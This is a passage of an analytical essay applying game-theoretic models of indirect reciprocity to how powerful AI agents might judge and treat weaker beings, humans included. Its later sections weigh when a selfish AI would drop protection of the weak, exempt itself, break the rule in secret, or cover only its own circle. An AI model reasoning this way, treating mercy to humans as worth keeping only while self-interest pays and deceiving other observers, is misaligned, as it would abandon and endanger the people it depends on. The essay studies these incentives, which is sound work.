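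The table shows opinions and payoffs when stern judges face an equally large group that uses another rule. The opinions come from Kessinger and colleagues, who assume that 2% of intended help fails and 2% of verdicts are wrong. The payoffs are calculated with their formula, using the usual benefit of 5 and cost of 1, and cover one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| Rival group's rule | Stern judges' good opinion of themselves | Rivals' good opinion of themselves | Rivals' good opinion of stern judges | Stern judges' good opinion of rivals | Payoff of a stern judge | Payoff of a rival |
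|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 96% | 96% | 83% | 75% | 3.55 | 3.31 |
| Image scoring | 96% | 73% | 78% | 65% | 3.47 | 2.64 |
| Shunning | 97% | 10% | 7% | 36% | 1.90 | 1.04 |

Stern judges and followers of simple standing help members of their own group equally often. But followers of simple standing, the more forgiving rule, think better of stern judges than stern judges think of them. Stern judges therefore receive more help from the other group than they give it, so they do better and the other group does worse.

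In most contests, a rule cannot spread from a handful of followers, because members of the larger group share their opinions with more of the people they meet. But stern judging can usually win when it starts with somewhat less than half of the population, and both stern judging and simple standing can displace image scoring even when they start with almost no followers. Stern judging does even better when people deal mostly with their own group. Pacheco and colleagues had already found that it won contests between whole tribes, and Kessinger and colleagues show that it can also win when individuals switch rules one at a time.

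*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* repeats the contest with payoffs that depend on a shared resource, such as a stock of fish. When the fish are nearly gone, even a selfish player does better with restraint than with greed. Stern judging remains the strongest of the four rules whether the resource is fixed or changes with people's behaviour. Image scoring never beats simple standing or stern judging, and it beats shunning only where the resource is fixed and poor. There, shunners cut themselves off from partners they badly need.

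These results assume that everyone in a group holds the same opinions. When each person forms her own, Kessinger and colleagues find that stern judging does badly and simple standing beats the other three. When several groups all use stern judging, disagreements between them also reduce cooperation. With a benefit of twice the cost, cooperation falls from 93% in one group to 71% in two, and with enough groups it is no longer stable.

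Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, let many more rules compete. They took all 2,080 distinct combinations of an action rule and an assessment rule up to third order, gave each of 50 players private opinions, and used a supercomputer to run about 550 million simulations. In a single mixed population, people helped less than 20% of the time. Some cooperative rules replaced defection, but unconditional helpers then spread because errors hurt them less, and defectors spread after them.

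Cooperation was much more common when the population consisted of many separate groups that occasionally copied one another, with nearly everyone helping over a wide range of benefits and error rates. The most successful rule was L1, Leimar and Hammerstein's version of standing. Because helping is always good under L1, disagreements spread less than they do under stern judging. If Carol thinks well of Ben and David does not, both will still approve when Anna helps Ben.

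This matters for someone like Ruth, who has a bad name because she has nothing to give. A donor who feeds her loses their own good name under stern judging but keeps it under L1. Conditions would favour stern judging if strong agents pooled everything they saw, and L1 if they kept separate records. Better communication among the strong could therefore lead to a harsher rule for people with bad names.

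### Why success among equals may not carry over

Stern judging wins in these models because its followers receive more help. An agent that never needs help gains nothing from this, so the rules differ for it only in how much help it must give. In the contests above, a stern judge facing followers of simple standing intends to help in about 86% of her turns as donor, and her rivals intend to help in about 90% of theirs. A shunner facing stern judges intends to help in about 9%. An agent that needed nothing would do best as a shunner, or by ignoring reputations and refusing everyone. A rule's success in these contests therefore tells us little about whether a dominant agent would adopt it.

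Selection also requires agents to copy others that are more successful, and a single dominant agent has no rivals to copy. Even several strong agents might be too few for the usual results to apply, because most of the theory assumes very large populations. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016) found in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* that which rules best promote cooperation depends on community size.

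When Glynatsi and colleagues test whether a rule is stable, they also assume that a newcomer can act differently from everyone else but can't change how everyone else judges her. That makes sense for one villager among thousands, but an agent that ran the shared record, or that the other observers depended on, could get them to adopt a rule that suited it.

The weak have no influence on the outcome. In the model of Kessinger and colleagues, someone treated badly by one group can join the other, which then grows. A newborn cannot switch groups, and neither could humans if every strong AI system came to ignore them. Even much smaller inequalities, such as those in Martinez-Vaquero's model of rich and poor, help intolerance spread.

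### What an observer would want from a rule

An observer that chose its rule deliberately would care about what the rule did for it, and it might want several things:

- forecasts of how a donor will treat the observer;
- deterrence, so that agents think twice before mistreating others;
- protection, should the observer one day become the weaker party;
- a low cost of applying the rule;
- agreement with other observers.

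Besides the four standard rules, it could adopt a fifth, which is to penalize whoever harms the weak. The table compares all five.

| Rule | Forecasts | Deterrence | Protection when weaker | Cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Fair | Weak, since punishing a refusal earns a bad name | Whatever its name | Low, since only the act matters | High |
| Simple standing | Fair | Good | Only with a good name | Must know recipients' names | Fair |
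| Stern judging | Fair | Strong | Only with a good name, and worse than none without one | Must know recipients' names | High with a shared record, poor without |
| Shunning | Poor | Weak, since good donors lose their names too | Only with a good name | Saves help but loses partners | High, mostly that others are bad |
| Penalize whoever harms the weak | Good, if callousness carries over | Good against harm, poor against neglect | Whatever its name | Depends on the penalty | Depends on who counts as weak |

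A strong observer can already guess how others will treat it while it is strong, since they would be foolish to cross it. It knows less about what they would do if they could mistreat it safely, and their treatment of the weak is evidence of that. The four standard rules mix this evidence with much that is less useful. For example, image scoring lowers people's standing for not giving, even when they are too poor to give, and shunning lowers it for a chance meeting with someone disreputable.

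Protection matters most for a former ruler, because it will probably have enemies. If those enemies convinced others that it had a bad reputation, followers of simple standing could abandon it without penalty. Under stern judging, its remaining friends would lose their own good reputations by helping it. An observer that feared losing power should therefore dislike stern judging, although that rule wins contests among equals. Image scoring would protect such an observer better, because others would get credit for helping it whatever it had done. The fifth rule would protect it from attack but not from being left to starve, unless the rule also counted abandoning a dependent as harm.

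Observers would have to agree on who the weak are. If the weak included every being weaker than the offender, anyone who ate beef would be an offender, and so would almost any agent that had cleared land or changed a planet. A rule that protected only one's makers would be much easier to agree on but much narrower. Harm is at least easier to recognize than neglect, as Bhui and colleagues argued about theft.

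### When nobody reports the harm

Harm to the weak is often hidden because the victims cannot complain, but this may weaken deterrence less than expected. In the model in Kim and Murase (2025), *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, observers see only some of what donors do, and a donor's reputation stays the same until someone next sees her act. If observers see one act in four, a cruel act is a quarter as likely to give her a bad reputation, but that reputation lasts four times as long on average. The two effects cancel exactly, so cooperation is no harder to sustain.

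The result depends on observers missing kind and cruel acts equally often. A master who starved his servants in private and gave alms in public would soon regain any good standing he had lost. An observer that wanted to protect the weak would have to look for the evidence that offenders hide, or refuse to let public generosity make up for hidden cruelty.

Kim and Murase also consider a different gap in information, in which donors sometimes do not know the recipient's reputation and treat him as unknown. This does make cooperation harder and brings back Nowak and Sigmund's threshold, so donors must know reputations more than one time in five. Punishment can lower the threshold. If donors also impose a loss of 3 on recipients they know to be bad, those recipients lose 8 instead of 5, and knowing reputations more than one time in eight is enough.

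Punishing lowers the donor's payoff too, and in this model she does it because she would otherwise lose her good reputation. A strong observer that doesn't need a good reputation would punish those who harm the weak only if it got something else in return.

### Mercy as insurance

One possible return is safety. Suppose an observer thinks it will one day be the weaker party with probability w, and that it would then lose L if a stronger agent mistreated it. Suppose also that adopting the rule against harming the weak lowers the chance of mistreatment by d, and that the rule costs k. The rule pays if

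w × d × L > k.

With L at 100, d at 0.2 and k at 2, the rule is worth adopting only if w exceeds 0.1. An observer with a 30% chance of becoming the weaker party would gain 6 in expected safety and give up 2. An observer with a 5% chance would gain only 1, so it should not adopt the rule. If an observer were certain to remain the stronger party, w would be zero and the rule would not benefit it at any value of d or L. It would reward mercy only if it had inherited a rule for doing so and kept it.

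The probability w includes the chances that an observer loses to a known rival, meets an older civilisation, or builds a successor that outgrows it. This probability falls over time if the observer gains power and finds nobody stronger. A young AI system that still depended on people might therefore adopt the rule for good reasons and later have good reasons to drop it.

Much depends on whether d is above zero, which could happen in two ways. First, a stronger agent could look at the observer's record and treat it accordingly, as Turchin and others who expect strong agents to reward mercy suggest. In that case, dropping the rule as soon as w fell would spoil the record. Second, the rule could become so common that third parties would penalize the stronger agent for mistreating the observer. This would protect a fallen observer only if the third parties were strong enough together that the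 stronger agent couldn't ignore them.

The same formula shows which rule an insurer should prefer. If the observer expects to have a bad name whenever it is weak, d is zero under simple standing. Under stern judging d could be negative, because third parties who helped the observer would lose standing.

### Who would pay to enforce the rule

If protection comes from third parties, each observer would like the others to provide it. Suppose there are ten observers, each has a 30% chance of becoming the weaker party, and each one that enforces the rule lowers the chance of mistreatment by 0.02. If all ten enforce it, each gains 6 in safety and loses 2 by enforcing, for a net gain of 4. But an observer that stops enforcing saves 2 and loses only 0.3 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.6 in safety, where 100 is the loss from being mistreated. Every observer has the same incentive to stop, and if they all do, nobody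 is safer.

*Why people punish defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) describes the general problem. People who punish cheats provide a public good, so second-order free riders, who behave well but leave the punishing to others, earn more than the punishers do.

Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, offer a solution in which punishing costs nothing. People in their model first decide whether to contribute to a common project. They then enter a long period of mutual aid, in which one member of the group at a time falls into need and the others can help. Those they call shunners contribute, and afterwards refuse to help anyone who did not. They lose no standing by this refusal, and it saves them the cost of helping. (Despite the name, they don't follow the shunning rule, under which they would lose their own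 good names.)

In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, contributing costs 5, help is worth 2 and costs 1, groups have 100 members, the mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average, and 5% of intended help fails. By their formula, taking part in the mutual aid is worth about 18 to each member, so nobody gains by refusing to contribute and losing the aid. People who contribute but go on helping everyone do worse than shunners, because they waste help on those in bad standing.

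The arrangement's stability doesn't depend on how much good the contribution does, so sparing the weak could replace the common project even though the weak give nothing back. Strong agents would refuse aid to any agent that had harmed those below it. Because each refusal would save the refusing agent something, the cost k in the insurance formula would be negative. The rule would then benefit the observer however unlikely the observer was to fall.

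But the solution only partly carries over, because an agent can withhold only what it would otherwise have given. Strong agents are more likely to trade with one another than to give one another aid, and both sides lose when one refuses a profitable trade. If a deal with a ruthless agent would have brought the observer 3, then k is 3 again, and with d at 0.2 and L at 100 the rule is worth following only if w exceeds 0.15. An agent strong enough to need no aid would also have no reason to belong to a system of mutual aid, so it would not mind being excluded.

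Panchanathan and Boyd also point out that the arrangement can stabilize any behaviour, even one that leaves the group worse off, as long as an agent loses less by it than it gains from mutual aid. Strong agents could use the arrangement to enforce a rule that everyone must help exploit the weak, and an agent that refused would lose its standing.

The model also doesn't show how such a rule would begin. Suppose most strong agents help one another and don't care how anyone treats the weak. If one of them starts refusing those who harm the weak, the others see it refuse agents in good standing, so they refuse it in turn. Panchanathan and Boyd found that when mutual aid lasts a long time, rare newcomers of this kind can spread only if they are heavily concentrated, for example if about half of the people in a newcomer's group share her strategy.

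The newcomers would do much better if many of them started together. Shunners can take over from less than half the population when the contribution benefits the group and the threat of exclusion is strong enough. If strong agents were few and able to talk to each other, they could arrange this more easily than villagers could. But mercy mostly benefits those outside the group, so strong agents would have less to gain from such an agreement.

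### Observers who would exempt themselves

An observer could penalize others for harming the weak while doing the same itself. Other agents' restraint would make it safer, and it would not have to restrain itself. A rule that bound everyone else would suit the strongest agent, and nobody could force that agent to accept a rule that bound it too.

Such an exemption would defeat the purpose of the insurance. The observer needs protection when another agent is stronger, but the exemption would then let that agent do as it likes, so d would be zero exactly when the observer needs it. An observer that took w seriously would want a rule that binds the strongest agent, including itself.

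A selfish observer could also choose a subtler rule that leaves some victims unprotected. It could say that strong agents must never mistreat weaker members of their own circle, and leave out humans and animals. If it expected to stay in the circle after losing power, this narrower rule would protect it just as well and restrict it less. The slaveholders around Colonel Lloyd had a code like this.

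The narrower rule is riskier for an observer that does not know who will judge it. A newcomer far stronger than the whole circle might not count any of its members as equals. The observer would then want the rule to cover beings as far below itself as it is below the newcomer, which might include humans. This argument applies only to observers who think such a meeting is likely enough to matter. It also assumes that the newcomer would compare the two gaps in power, when it might instead consider whether the beings in question can reason, keep promises or be useful.

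An observer could also break the rule secretly. Secrecy works best against victims who cannot speak, so the weakest would have the least protection. But if other observers found out, they would learn that it was cruel and had deceived them, and they would have more reason to doubt its promises than if it had never supported the rule.

### Observers who would see mercy as waste

An observer might instead think less of an agent for spending resources on the weak, since those resources could have gone into something the observer wanted to buy. The observer might also take mercy as a sign that the agent would let sentiment interfere with business, or had failed to notice that nobody could punish it for cruelty. This judgment would be reasonable among agents competing so hard that small losses are fatal.

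If Turchin is right about how few resources looking after humanity would take, an AI that did so would have only slightly less to sell, and a buyer would hardly notice. The objection is stronger against an agent that protected every weak being it met, since that could use up a large part of its resources.

A ruthless agent that saves resources by discarding others once they stop being useful may also discard the observer. Suppose a merciful partner would bring the observer 97 and a ruthless one 100. By choosing the merciful partner, the observer gives up 3 for a lower risk of mistreatment if it later becomes the weaker party. If that choice lowers the risk by 0.2 and mistreatment would lose the observer 100, it should choose the merciful partner when its chance of becoming weaker is above 15%.

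That calculation assumes that mercy to the weak predicts how an agent treats a weakened partner. If observers could inspect the ruthless agent's code and confirm that it would keep its contracts even with a ruined partner, that agent would be as safe as the merciful one and worth 3 more.
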